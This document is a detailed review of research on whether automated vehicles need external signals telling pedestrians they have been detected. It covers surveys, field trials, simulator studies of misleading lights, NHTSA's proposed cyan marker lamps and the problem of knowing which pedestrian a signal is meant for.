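| Whether it has detected me | 3.93 | 3.87 |
| Whether it is going to start moving | 3.88 | 3.84 |
| How fast it is going | 3.64 | 3.60 |

The averages suggest that people wanted to know they had been detected about as much as they wanted to know what the shuttle would do next, although the paper's abstract calls detection the most important message. Detection ranked third in the shared space and second in the marked lane, and only speed was clearly less important than the other messages. Detection and turning were among the top messages in La Rochelle, while no message stood out in Trikala.

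People taking the survey could also rate everything as important, and they nearly did. Four scores lie within about a tenth of a point of one another, so they are little help to a designer who can fit only two or three messages on a vehicle.

People in La Rochelle and Trikala preferred a sound to a light as the signal that the shuttle had detected them, while people in Lausanne preferred a light. A beep reaches someone who is looking elsewhere, but everyone else within earshot hears it too, so it is worse than a light at showing whom the vehicle has seen.

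*Designing the interaction of automated vehicles with other traffic participants* (Schieben, Wilbrink and colleagues, 2019) reports on interviews and focus groups from the same European project, CityMobil2. In 2014, interviewers in Braunschweig and Leeds showed 26 people pictures of traffic scenes and asked what they would want to know from a driverless vehicle. At traffic lights, all 26 expected the vehicle to stop, and they saw no need for extra information about its manoeuvre. But at both traffic lights and zebra crossings, participants still wanted confirmation that the vehicle had detected them, since detection is the main doubt left at such places.

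One of the participants who imagined themselves as cyclists wanted a symbol for "cyclist detected" and said that, on seeing it, "I would just ride on". That person would have taken the signal to mean that the vehicle would yield, although it meant only that the vehicle had detected a cyclist.

Twenty residents of La Rochelle took part in the two focus groups, about a month after the shuttles had left. They also wanted to know whether the vehicle had detected them. But they did not ask for a signal every time it detected something, and suggested a warning sound, like the one on a bus, for people who were in its way. A warning that someone is in the way is nearly the opposite of a friendly acknowledgement.

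### From being seen to being let across

*A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival* (Schwartz and Gronier, 2025) describes two online focus groups held in April 2021, each with seven people in Luxembourg. Before seeing any designs, participants proposed their own signals, many of which were meant to show that the car had noticed a pedestrian. One suggested lights that change colour when the car detects pedestrians nearby. Another wanted a beep to show that the car "has seen us and will stop". A third imagined a watch whose vibration would mean "you can go ahead, you've been spotted".

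The last two proposals combine a message that the car has seen the pedestrian with a promise or a permission, much as the cyclist did. Participants seem to have treated being seen and being let across as one event, which in everyday traffic they often are. They also pointed out that with any such signal, when several people are waiting at the kerb, each may not know which of them it is meant for.

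In a second session, each group discussed 20 existing designs and voted for those that were easiest to understand and safest. All 14 people voted on both questions for a green pedestrian crossing that the car projects onto the road. The most popular light-based design got ten votes on each. The projected crossing is an advisory signal that shows where to walk without addressing a particular pedestrian. The vote may have been unanimous partly because people who vote after a group discussion can influence one another. Still, participants who had asked for a sign that the car had seen them preferred one telling them that they could cross.

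In *How Pedestrians like Automated Vehicles to Communicate via Light-Based eHMIs* (Johannsen, Waldmann and colleagues, 2025), 37 German participants watched in groups as a Volkswagen van either stopped for a pedestrian or drove on. A panel of lights on the front was blank, or showed a line for automated driving, an animation of the van slowing, stopping and setting off, or both. When the van stopped, participants preferred the animation, explaining that they wanted the vehicle to actively notice them when it let them cross. When the van drove on, they had no clear preference.

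None of the four displays was designed to show that the vehicle had seen the pedestrian. People chose a display that showed what the vehicle intended to do, and said they wanted to know it had seen them. This fits the findings from Turin and Gothenburg that pedestrians take a yielding light as proof that the vehicle has detected them. A survey that asks only why people like a signal could therefore record strong demand for this assurance even where a signal of intent already provides it.

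Mercedes-Benz ran light studies in Sindelfingen and at its Immendingen test site. According to the company's account in Robotics and Automation News, most participants preferred turquoise, and all of them favoured a display visible from every side. The company also says that people want light signals above all in situations where they used to interact with the driver. It doesn't give sample sizes or the questions asked, and it was recommending turquoise to an industry standards body at the time. More importantly, the two stated preferences concern colour and visibility, so they don't show that people wanted the rows of dots on the roof that signalled that the car had recognised them.

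### What "I CAN SEE YOU" suggests to a stranger

Several of these participants took "it has seen me" to mean "it will stop". *Crowdsourced Assessment of 227 Text-Based eHMIs for a Crossing Scenario* (Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter, 2022) can help check how common that inference is. The researchers placed 227 texts on the front of a car in a photograph and asked people online whether they would cross. Each person saw 80 of the texts and answered on a slider from 0 (would not cross) to 100 (would cross). The researchers kept the answers of 908 people from 54 countries, more than half of them from Venezuela.

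| Text on the car | Average willingness to cross | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| RECOGNIZED | 46.1% | 22.2 |
| I CAN SEE YOU | 48.3% | 24.2 |
| I HAVE SEEN YOU | 50.9% | 25.1 |
| I SEE YOU | 52.0% | 24.5 |
| CAR SLOWS DOWN | 54.8% | 24.5 |
| WILL NOT GO | 49.0% | 31.4 |

All four awareness messages scored close to 50%, so on average they moved people neither towards crossing nor away from it. Language does not explain this, because "I see you" and "I have seen you" scored about the same in Spanish. Instructions such as "CROSS PLEASE" and "DO NOT CROSS" had much stronger effects, each in the intended direction.

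An average of 50% could mean that everyone was undecided, or that half would cross and half would not. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers spread around the average, helps distinguish the two. It would be 50 if people had split evenly between the two ends of the slider, and about 29 if their answers had been spread evenly along it. For the awareness messages it was 22 to 25, so the answers clustered somewhat around the middle, but many people still leaned one way or the other, and some would treat "I CAN SEE YOU" as a reason to cross.

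Bazilinskyy and colleagues argue that this neutrality is useful because, if a car's sensors do not cover the whole scene, a message that acknowledges the pedestrian and leaves the decision to her is safer than one that urges her to walk. That is a good argument for the wording, but it depends on people being as reserved when they see the message on a moving car as they were when they saw it in a photograph. The photograph also showed a driver at the wheel and gave no sign of whether the car was braking. The slider recorded willingness to cross, so a score of 48% does not mean that people disliked the message.

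### Reasons people give, and reasons researchers supply

The best-documented reason people want an awareness signal is that they doubt whether an automated vehicle has detected them. People raised this doubt in Braunschweig, Leeds, La Rochelle and Luxembourg, including some who had ridden in driverless shuttles and some who had never seen one. Schieben and colleagues also cite an interview study by Hagenzieker and colleagues in which 29 cyclists looked at photographs of cars and expected a human driver to detect them more often than an automated car would. Such doubts may fade, since participants in Calgary and Luxembourg expected pedestrians to need less help once driverless cars became familiar. One person in Luxembourg thought this would take five or six years.

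People worry about whether the technology can detect pedestrians at all, as well as whether a particular vehicle has seen them. In Gothenburg, participants took a change in the light as evidence that the sensors were working, so a signal can serve as an ongoing check of the equipment. The participants in Luxembourg feared bugs, hacking and missed pedestrians. To judge whether the cars were reliable, they also asked for test results, accident statistics and public information about the algorithms, so a light is only one of several ways to address this doubt. Residents of La Rochelle asked whether the shuttle had a system for detecting people, and Schieben and colleagues suggested that they might not know how it worked. If that interpretation is right, a leaflet might have helped as much as a light.

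People also say they miss eye contact. A resident of La Rochelle explained that eye contact often settles who gives way and that its absence leaves doubt. In Swedish studies that Schieben and colleagues review, people faced with a distracted, sleeping or absent driver said they would not cross because nothing showed that the driver had noticed them. These statements are good evidence of what people believe they rely on, but weaker evidence of what they use, because the MIT photographs showed that a driver's eyes are rarely visible.

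The idea that a signal can replace eye contact comes mostly from designers. Mercedes, for instance, describes its roof lights as recreating eye contact. Pedestrians have been less convinced by literal imitations, such as the animated face in Calgary. One participant in Luxembourg said that a wave from a driver gives confidence because "we have seen each other". A lamp can show only that the vehicle has seen the pedestrian.

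There is little evidence that people want a car to acknowledge them as persons. A participant in Luxembourg proposed lights in the shape of a smile to "humanize the car", and one in Calgary felt more confident on hearing a human-sounding voice. The German participants' wish for the van to notice them actively also sounds social, but it may have been largely about permission to cross. They expressed it about a van that was letting them cross, and had no clear preference when the van did not stop. Someone who values acknowledgement for its own sake might want it at least as much in the second case. None of these studies was designed to separate the signal's social value from its value as information.

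People's comments give even less evidence that they want a sense of control. Two of the ten participants in the Calgary car test felt more responsible for the crossing decision when the vehicle had no interface, and one of them pointed out that there was nobody to wave to. That could be a wish for influence over the car. But five of the ten said that the interfaces reduced their responsibility, in one case "to zero". They were glad to hand the decision over, which is almost the opposite of wanting control. The clearest requests for control came from Luxembourg, where one person thought that pedestrians should signal to the car and another imagined pressing a button to raise a barrier across the road. An awareness signal would give neither of them control over the vehicle and could at most confirm that their request had arrived.

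### Wanting a signal and acting on it

People can want a signal that makes no difference to how they cross. Schieben and colleagues describe a test-track study by Clamann and colleagues in which a vehicle displayed either crossing advice or its current speed. Participants crossed as they did with no display, relying mainly on the size of the gap in front of the vehicle, but about half said they would benefit from a display. In an experiment by Faas and colleagues, displays also improved how people felt without improving traffic flow. In a Stanford field study, pedestrians mostly crossed as usual in front of a car that seemed to have no driver and had no signal to show that it had seen them.

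One reason people say they want a signal is that saying so takes no effort. A person filling in a questionnaire does not have to find the lamp in bright sunlight, wait for it to light up or look away from another car to read it. Being asked also suggests that a signal is needed. People who have just heard that there will be no driver, and that researchers want to know what should replace the driver, are unlikely to say that nothing should.

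At the kerb, the vehicle's movement usually informs people's decisions before the signal does. One participant in the Segway test sometimes crossed before the prototype had finished signalling, and said the decision depended mainly on how fast and how close the vehicle was. Yet all ten people in that test had called awareness cues important. People are also poor at judging what influenced their decisions. Most of the Chinese participants who watched videos of a labelled car said that the label had mattered to them, although it had not changed when they decided to cross.

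Finally, people may want the signal for comfort. It can make a pedestrian less anxious even if she crosses at the same moment she would have without it, which is a real benefit that measurements of crossing time don't capture. Ratings taken during encounters are the right evidence for this benefit, and they are less favourable to awareness signals than answers to general questions are.

The groups in Luxembourg also wanted the car to always let pedestrians cross, and to slow down gradually to show that it had detected them. They thought a car that did this would need no other signal except in extreme cases, when it could not stop.

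## Vehicles and signals on public roads

The groups in Luxembourg thought that a car that always slowed for pedestrians would hardly need a signal. In *Ghost driver*, a 2016 study at Stanford University, Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues tried something close to this. They hid a driver in a car-seat costume and drove a car with no external signal through a crosswalk and a traffic circle, where 67 people encountered it. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver, yet they managed the encounter smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out.

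An awareness signal would not have helped the pedestrian much in that moment, because it would have shown only that the car had detected her. The car's wheels were still turning towards her, and she needed to know whether it would keep going. The study did not include a car with a signal, so it cannot show whether a signal would have made the ordinary crossings more comfortable.

### Lights on a campus road

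*Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (Chen, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) compared a car with and without lights on the main road of the University of Waterloo in Canada. The researchers covered the windows of the car, a Lincoln saloon, with film that let through 2.5% of visible light, which hid the driver. The car stopped at the same crosswalk on every pass and waited for pedestrians.

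The car showed no lights on the first 12 passes. On the next 12, it displayed signals of its status and intent. A small marker meant that the car was driving itself, a shrinking strip meant that it was slowing, a steady turquoise strip meant that it had stopped, and a blinking strip meant that it was about to leave. The driver always switched on the slowing signal 30 metres before the crosswalk, whether or not anyone was there, so nothing on the car showed that it had detected a particular person.

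Cameras recorded 166 pedestrians, and another part of the study asked 15 volunteers about their encounter.

| | No lights | Lights |
|---|---|---|
| Looked directly at the car | 14 of 52 (27%) | 31 of 114 (27%) |
| Changed their behaviour after looking | 7 of 14 (50%) | 14 of 31 (45%) |
| – hesitated before crossing | 4 | 3 |
| – let the car go first | 2 | 3 |
| – started to jog | 1 | 4 |
| – stopped after crossing to take photos | 0 | 4 |
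| Volunteers who felt comfortable and safe crossing | 4 of 7 (57%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |

The comfort figures are too imprecise to show whether the lights made a difference. If one more person in the second group had felt comfortable, that group's share would have been 5 of 8, or 63%, which is higher than the first group's. By a standard calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 46 percentage points to a rise of about 36. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70%, the researchers would have needed about 90 people in each group. The sample was also unusual, since 14 of the 15 participants were men and none was older than 24.

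The comparison of behaviour is only slightly better. The true effect could be anything from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 24, and even that range is too narrow because people who cross together copy one another. The totals also mix very different reactions. They include people who took a photo of the car after crossing, which is hardly a sign of doubt. Without them, the share in the second group drops to 10 of 31, or 32%. Hesitation alone fell from 29% to 10%, as it should if the signal is useful, but a gap of that size would arise by chance about 18% of the time, and it is easy to find one promising result in a table after seeing the data.

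The order of the passes is another problem, because all the passes without lights came first and more than twice as many pedestrians crossed during the later ones. Chen and colleagues noticed that people rarely checked the traffic if somebody else was already on the crosswalk, so a busier crossing could change behaviour by itself.

The share of people who looked at the Waterloo car was the same with and without lights. Nearly three-quarters never looked directly at it, so no visual message could have reached them. In Leeds, Athens and Munich, by contrast, 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle. This may be because pedestrians had no priority at most of those sites, whereas the Waterloo car approached a crosswalk that groups of students were using. Looking "directly at" a car may also be a stricter standard than looking towards it.

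Someone in the middle of such a group gains little from being told that the car has seen her, since it can't reach her without hitting the people around her. Chen and colleagues thought that the first and last people to cross took responsibility for watching the traffic. The last person might well benefit from an awareness signal, because a car waiting for the crosswalk to clear could set off without having noticed a straggler. Nobody in the experiment saw such a signal.

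### Why the lights did so little

Chen and colleagues suggest that pedestrians either did not notice the lights or did not understand them. Four of the eight volunteers who met the car with lights mentioned them when asked what stood out. All four assumed the lights showed what the car intended to do, but none knew how to read them.

Chen and colleagues offer the same explanation for an earlier trial by Ford and Virginia Tech, in which a hidden driver took a car with light signals through the streets of Arlington, Virginia. Those signals also showed the car's intention and had little effect on pedestrians. The researchers cite the trial as an unpublished 2018 report and give no figures, so it adds little to their own result.

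Their other experiments help explain what went wrong. In a parking lot, 28 people looked straight ahead while the car approached from the side at 5 km/h, and said "stop" when they noticed it or its lights. They noticed a steady turquoise light at 5.8 metres on average, and a blinking or moving one at about 8 metres. At 30 km/h, a car covers 8 metres in about one second. People saw the car before its lights in sunny and overcast conditions, and saw the lights first only at night. The campus test took place in the morning, when lights would have done little to alert someone who wasn't looking.

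Even people who were watching the car did not rely on its lights while it was moving. On a test track, the Lincoln drove itself towards participants at 40 km/h, with a safety driver at the wheel. It showed a light from 100 metres away and then either braked or drove past. Participants stayed clear of the lane and signalled with their arms whether they would cross. The lights made no significant difference among the 19 who completed these trials. When the car was going to stop, people decided at an average distance of 33.7 metres with no light, 31.2 metres with a steady turquoise light and 34.0 metres with the shrinking strip. As in many experiments on closed sites, people seem to have judged the car by its speed and distance, although some may not have seen the lights clearly from so far away.

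The lights had a large effect once the car was standing still. The car waited 20 seconds before driving off. With no warning, 14 participants kept indicating that they would cross for an average of 18.8 seconds, until about a second before the car moved. When a steady amber light came on after 10 seconds, they stopped indicating this at 14.8 seconds, and with a blinking light at 15.8 seconds.

A light that shows when a stationary car is about to leave gives a pedestrian information she can't get elsewhere. This kind of moment also caused trouble at Stanford. An awareness signal could not provide the same information, because a car may detect someone at the kerb and still be about to set off.

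### Pedestrians who have been passengers

Nine of the 19 people on the track had ridden in the car before the trials, and those nine took more risks in front of it, whatever lights it showed. The steady amber light was supposed to discourage people from crossing while the car approached, and participants who had not taken the ride understood this. Those who trusted the car after their ride assumed instead that both the amber and the turquoise lights meant the car had seen them and would stop.

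People took these lights to mean that the car had detected them and would stop, although the lights were not awareness signals. Participants in Turin also took an intent signal to mean that the car had detected them, but there it had, and it was braking. In Waterloo, the same assumption led people to misread a warning.

The evidence for the effect of the ride is weaker than it looks, because the statistical test treated roughly 120 trials from only 19 people as separate observations, which exaggerates how certain the result is. Still, having ridden in a car that drives itself well is a plausible reason to trust it when on foot. In cities with robotaxis, many pedestrians have also been passengers.

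### What a robotaxi's yielding message conveys

Waymo's robotaxis have a roof display that shows pedestrians when the car is yielding to them. This is an intent signal, but it also implies detection, since a car can't deliberately yield to somebody it hasn't detected. A pedestrian who understands the display therefore learns everything an awareness signal conveys, and also that the car is yielding, which matters more for her decision.

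Another advantage of the yielding message is that a pedestrian doesn't need to know why a car isn't showing it. The car may have failed to detect her, or it may have detected her but not be yielding. She should wait in both cases.

The display still does not show whom its message is for. If a car stops for a man crossing from the left and a woman arrives on the right, she may think the message applies to her, although the car's software may not have taken her into account. A signal that pointed at each person the car was yielding to would solve this. Pointing is the part of awareness signals that a yielding message does not replace.

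Robotaxi operators are much better placed than university researchers to test whether such displays work. A company could show the message on a random half of the times its cars yield, and use the cars' sensors to measure how long pedestrians take to start crossing. Leaving the display blank would not put anyone at more risk, as long as the cars yielded in the same way. If the time to start crossing typically varied by about a second from one person to the next, around 400 encounters in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 seconds. The test would include people with shopping, children and phones, and none of them would know they were taking part. It would not measure how safe they felt, so someone would still have to ask them.

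### The American proposal for cyan lamps

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency, announced a proposal on 23 October 2026 that would let automated vehicles carry cyan marker lamps. It would amend Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 108, which governs vehicle lighting. The official notice is titled "Modernization of FMVSS No. 108 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles" (ADS stands for automated driving system), and PRIA's *NHTSA Revives Rules for Car Bulb Size Reporting* lists it as document 2026-21794.

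The lamps would signal the vehicle's status. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026), they could be lit only while the automated system is driving and nobody in the vehicle is expected to watch the road. A car that steers itself under a driver's supervision therefore could not use them.

A lit lamp could keep a pedestrian from mistaking a passenger in the driver's seat for the driver. Potter reports in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that Mercedes-Benz tested turquoise lights on cars with its Drive Pilot system in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025. Chen and colleagues note that an industry standard, SAE J3134, had already recommended turquoise for marker lamps in 2019, though Potter traces the idea to the Mercedes-Benz tests. NHTSA's specifications draw on that standard.

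A vehicle could have four to eight lamps, with one or two at the front, at the rear and on each side, all at least 15 inches (38 centimetres) above the ground. They would have to shine steadily and switch on and off together. The lamps would be optional, but manufacturers that installed them could not add other cyan lights along the body.

Neither EconoTimes nor Potter describes any provision for telling pedestrians that a vehicle has detected them, that it will yield or that they should cross. The technical conditions would prevent the cyan lamps from giving such messages. The lamps must shine steadily and all switch together, so they can't pulse to announce a stop or light up only on the side where a pedestrian is. The ban on extra cyan lights also seems to rule out the light band on the Munich BMW, at least in its original colour. A manufacturer that wanted to add an awareness signal would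 need another colour or a different kind of display.

The proposal's restriction would give cyan one meaning on every car, so people would need to learn it only once. On the experimental Mercedes S-Class, by contrast, turquoise meant automated driving, braking or setting off, depending on its rhythm.

But they might learn the wrong meaning. In another of the Waterloo experiments, 17 people saw different lights on a stationary car and pressed a button marked "Stop" or "Go". Before anyone had explained the lights, most pressed "Go" for steady turquoise, and participants described the colour as calm and mellow. But a marker lamp stays lit even when a car drives past at full speed. Participants couldn't answer "I don't know", so the result may overstate how many people would take the lamp as permission to cross. On the test track, steady turquoise did not significantly affect people's decisions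 about an approaching car, but the car showed it only when it was going to stop. Neither experiment tested the dangerous case, in which a car approaches with steady turquoise lit and drives past.

Explaining what the light means may prevent the mistake. Participants in Braunschweig had learned that a steady cyan band meant only automated driving, and they did not step out any sooner when they saw it. They felt more uneasy with the steady band than with no light, but this may be because they were waiting for the pulse that signalled yielding. The American proposal has no such pulse, so its light might not cause the same unease.

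Because the lamps would be optional, a pedestrian who saw no lamp couldn't assume that somebody was driving the car. If 20 of every 100 cars on a street were driverless and half of those had lit lamps, the other 10 driverless cars would be among the 90 cars without them.

The lamps may also be hard to see. The 2019 standard allows a daytime brightness of 2.5 to 300 candela. The marker in Waterloo was 13 centimetres long and reached 28 candela, so a compliant lamp could be more than ten times as bright as that marker or less than a tenth as bright.

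EconoTimes reports that NHTSA has not quantified any safety benefit from the lamps and considers the available information insufficient to justify making them compulsory. That is a fair reading of the research. In the experiment by Faas and colleagues, a status signal raised trust and perceived safety, but there is no good evidence that it makes crossing safer. Chen and colleagues recommend marker lamps because some pedestrians could not tell that the car was automated. The lamps would probably help people recognise such cars, but that would not necessarily make them cross more safely.

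Pedestrians may not be the main audience for the blue-green lamps. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*, presents them as a way for other motorists to recognise automated trucks. The proposal is part of a wider revision of standards that, in the words of NHTSA's chief counsel, "were written for vehicles with human drivers". The same notice would drop some requirements for turn-signal and headlight controls in vehicles without manual controls. NHTSA set a 25 November deadline for public comments and will then decide whether to adopt the rule.

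### Proposals in Europe and China

Two European research projects have proposed that vehicles signal more to pedestrians than their driving mode. Neither proposal is law, but they show what a regulator would have to add if it wanted such signals.

| Proposal | Vehicle is driving itself | What the vehicle will do | Vehicle has detected someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's cyan lamps | Optional | No | No |
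| German principles of 2023 | Recommended | Recommended | Only as an example of a directed signal |
| Draft rule from the HEIDI project | Not among its three messages | Yes | Yes |

China is studying similar ways to identify highly automated vehicles, according to Potter. That also concerns status and not awareness.

A regulator can check a status lamp fairly easily, because the lamp only has to match the vehicle's mode. A detection message is harder to check, because it can be right about one pedestrian and wrong about the person beside her. To approve it, a regulator would have to test how reliably the vehicle detects people in rain, in the dark and behind parked cars, and whether it directs the signal at the right person. The HEIDI draft covers part of this by requiring reliable detection at 30 metres. NHTSA can standardise its lamps without such a requirement, and without deciding whether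 pedestrians should be told that a car has seen them.

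## Experiments in which the signal misleads

An awareness signal can mislead a pedestrian in three ways. It can light up when the car has detected nobody. It can light up because the car has detected her, but she may take it to mean that the car will stop. It can also light up because the car has detected someone near her, and she may think the signal is for her. Only the first is a technical fault, and the other two can happen even when the car's sensors and lamps work perfectly.

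Almost all experiments with misleading signals use intent or advisory signals. If a car signals "I am giving way" and then drives on, that signal was false, but the signal "I have seen you" could still have been true. The results therefore apply to awareness signals only to the extent that people take "it has seen me" to mean "it will stop".

### When the light comes on but the car does not brake

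Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, 2020) tested an intent signal in a University of Leeds simulator, a nine-metre-long room where participants could walk across a virtual one-lane road. Sixty people aged 18 to 35 each met a car 50 times. The car came round a corner at 48 km/h, and a bright white band around it pulsed when it was going to yield. Participants had read that a lit band meant the car was yielding and that an unlit band meant it might or might not yield.

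For half of the participants, the light came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the other half one second after. Everyone saw 18 correct signals, mixed with runs in which the light stayed off. On the 37th run, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed. This happened again on the last run, after six more correct signals.

The researchers excluded seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that were not yielding, which left 53.

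| On the road as the car passed | Light normally before braking (28 people) | Light normally after braking (25 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | 10 (36%) | 9 (36%) |
| Second failure | 0 | 5 (20%) |

The light was almost certainly the reason. In 12 earlier runs, the car had driven past with the light off, and only 4 of the 53 people had ever been on the road as it passed. In the first failure, those who were on the road had started walking as soon as the light came on, when the car was less than three seconds away and had not slowed. Some noticed in time and stepped back, but others were more than a metre into the lane when the car hit them.

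The researchers had expected more people to step out in the group used to the early light. That group did enter the road sooner in ordinary runs. But both groups had learned that the light was always right, and they did equally badly in the first failure, so delaying the light until the car is braking did not protect people.

Before the failure, people trusted the car more with the light on than with it off. In the failures, average trust fell to about 2 on a 1-to-10 scale. It recovered on the next correct run, though in the early-light group it stayed somewhat lower than before. Both groups also waited longer before stepping out.

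Pedestrians could learn from experience that an awareness light means the car is yielding, even though nobody would tell them so. If cars stop for nearly everyone they signal to, the light will predict a stop about as well as the band in Leeds did, but people will soon see that it doesn't mean the car will stop if cars often signal and drive on. The danger is therefore probably greatest when cars with a lit signal almost always yield. One could test this by repeating the experiment with a light explained as "the car has detected you" and varying how often the car stops.

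### One failure and many

*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) reported a more reassuring result with an advisory display. Eighteen people in virtual-reality headsets each encountered a car 12 times. The display showed a green walking figure when the car was going to stop and a yellow hand when it was not. For nine participants, the display was wrong on the ninth encounter. Some saw the green figure on a car that drove on, and others saw the hand on a car that stopped.

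None of the nine crossed on that run. On the other 207 runs, everyone did what the display indicated. Trust, perceived safety and confidence in the car fell sharply on the ninth run and recovered on the tenth.

This does not contradict the Leeds result. The two kinds of error alternated between participants, so only four or five people saw the dangerous one. If each had a 36% chance of stepping out, as in Leeds, there would be an 11% to 17% chance that none did. The participants who saw the hand on a stopping car waited because of the hand, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that malfunctions lead people to ignore the display.

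The researchers also report that perceived safety and confidence differed significantly between the groups, and they attribute this to the malfunction. But in their table of averages, the group that saw the malfunction gave the higher ratings, for example 4.31 out of 5 for safety compared with 3.88. The evidence for a loss of trust therefore comes from the drop on the ninth run rather than from this comparison.

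Afterwards, only two of the nine participants who had seen a wrong display said the car had not behaved as they expected. The nine may have been judging all 12 runs together. But if people soon forget an error or never recognise it as one, it will not make them more careful.

Frequent errors affect trust more strongly. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* (Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues, 2022), 36 people watched videos of a car in a parking lot. A light on the car showed its status and whether it would yield. Nobody had told them that the light could be wrong. Their average trust was 4.75 out of 7 at the start and 5.32 after 18 correct runs. After another 18 runs, six of them with a wrong signal, it fell to 4.04, below where it started.

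Participants aged 65 and over trusted the light more than younger ones did, with averages of 5.17 and 4.29 across the whole experiment. The errors also did less to lower older participants' opinion of its usefulness. This is worrying because older pedestrians are more likely to suffer severe injuries in a collision. However, the participants only pressed a key, so the study does not show whether the older ones would have taken more risks on foot.

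### A car that slows for something else

In these experiments, the signal was wrong. Lee and colleagues studied a more ordinary situation, in which a car brakes near a pedestrian for an unrelated reason. Thirty people wearing headsets stood beside a one-lane road. Two cars were waiting at a red light 34 metres to their left. Two more approached from the right at 48 km/h, three seconds apart, and participants could cross between them if they felt comfortable.

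The second car always slowed down. In 24 of the 30 runs in each block, it stopped for the participant. In the other six, it braked more gently and rolled past to join the queue. Participants completed one block with no signal, one with a slowly pulsing light band and one with the more familiar flashing headlights. Both signals were intended to mean "I am giving way", but the researchers did not explain them to participants. The signals came on whenever the car began to brake, even if it was not going to stop for the participant.

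When the car was joining the queue, people crossed in front of it on 54% to 57% of runs, whichever signal it showed. Most of them set off as soon as the first car had passed, when the second was still about 40 metres away. The signals could make more difference to people who hesitated and then crossed while the car was between 39 and 6 metres away.

| Runs in which people crossed with the car 6 to 39 metres away | No signal | Pulsing band | Flashing headlights |
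|---|---|---|---|
| Car stopping for them | 21% | 21% | 34% |
| Car joining the queue | 11% | 7% | 17% |

People could partly tell from the car's movement why it was braking, since about twice as many crossed when it was stopping for them. The headlights encouraged crossing in both situations, while the band had no reliable effect in either.

There were 14 collisions, 11 of them when the car flashed its headlights. Those 11 amount to 6% of the runs in which a car with flashing headlights joined the queue, compared with less than 1% for the other two conditions combined. These figures exclude one participant whom the car hit on 17 of 18 such runs. Only five of the other 29 participants had collisions, so the headlights seem to have been very dangerous for a few people rather than slightly dangerous for everyone.

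Familiarity with the signal probably explains the difference. A signal can mislead people only if they think they know what it means, and the unexplained band meant little to them. In the earlier Leeds experiment, a band whose meaning had been explained led a third of participants into the road. If awareness signals work the same way, the designs that people understand most easily, such as the words "I SEE YOU", may also mislead them soonest.

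The queue is a bigger problem for an awareness signal than for an intent signal. A properly working intent signal would stay off because the car is not giving way to the pedestrian, but an awareness signal would rightly come on if the car had detected her. She would then know that the car had detected her and was slowing down, and could easily conclude that it was slowing down for her, as viewers of Onkhar's videos seem to have done when the driver turned towards them.

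### What a true signal leaves out

A car can also detect a pedestrian, try to stop and fail. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the child suddenly came out from behind a tall SUV. The car detected the child immediately and braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. The child stood up immediately and walked to the pavement. Waymo estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The account and estimate are both from Waymo, which said that NHTSA intended to investigate.

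If the car had carried an awareness lamp that lit up at the moment of detection, the child would have had about 0.7 seconds to see the lamp, understand it and step back while the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph. This assumes braking at 7 m/s², a reasonable figure for hard braking on a dry road. The message "I have seen you" also gives no reason to step back. Before detection, the lamp would have been dark, but a child behind a tall SUV could hardly have seen it.

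If pedestrians are to rely on a detection message for safety, the car therefore needs to limit when it shows one. For example, it could show the message only when it has detected someone early enough to stop. That would make the message more useful, but it would then indicate that the car can stop as well as that it has detected someone.

A true signal also covers only one vehicle. On a road with two lanes, a car may stop for a pedestrian and signal that it has seen her while the car in the next lane has not. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2024) tested a possible remedy with 32 people in virtual reality. In one version, the stopped car projected a green crossing onto the road regardless of traffic in the other lane. In another, it projected a red crossing that turned green only when both lanes were safe. This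 version made people feel safer and cross more cautiously, although the red crossing confused some of them. These signals advise pedestrians on whether to cross, but an awareness signal could work in a similar way if it lit up only when every approaching car had detected the pedestrian. All the cars, including those with human drivers, would then have to share data.

### Two pedestrians and one lamp

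The addressee problem is that a signal may not show which pedestrian the car has detected. Suppose a man and a woman are waiting on the same kerb, and a car has a single lamp that lights up whenever it detects a pedestrian. The car has detected the man but not the woman, who is standing in deep shade. Both see the lamp light up and conclude that the car has seen them, and the woman cannot tell from the lamp that she is wrong.

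Such a lamp is almost useless to a pedestrian who is not alone. Suppose the car has a 90% chance of detecting each person, independently of the others, and never signals by mistake. If the woman is alone and the lamp is lit, the car has certainly detected her. If the man is there too, the lamp lights up in 99% of cases, and the chance that the car has detected her when it is lit is 0.90/0.99, or about 91%, barely higher than the 90% chance before she looked.

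An undirected intent signal is less of a problem when two pedestrians are on the same kerb. If the car stops for one, it also stops for the other standing beside them. The second pedestrian can therefore use a signal meant for the first, unless they are further along the road, beyond the point where the car will stop.

*Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) reviewed 54 papers about traffic with several vehicles or pedestrians. Thirty of them discussed the difficulty of telling whom a signal is meant for, more than discussed any other issue. The most worrying result in the review is from a virtual-reality study by Dey and colleagues, in which signals not directed at anyone in particular made people more willing to cross than no signal did, even when the car was yielding to somebody else. According to the review, *Scaling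 up Automated Vehicles' eHMI Communication Designs to Interactions with Multiple Pedestrians* (Wilbrink, Nuttelmann and Oehl, 2021) also found that the presence of other pedestrians adds uncertainty.

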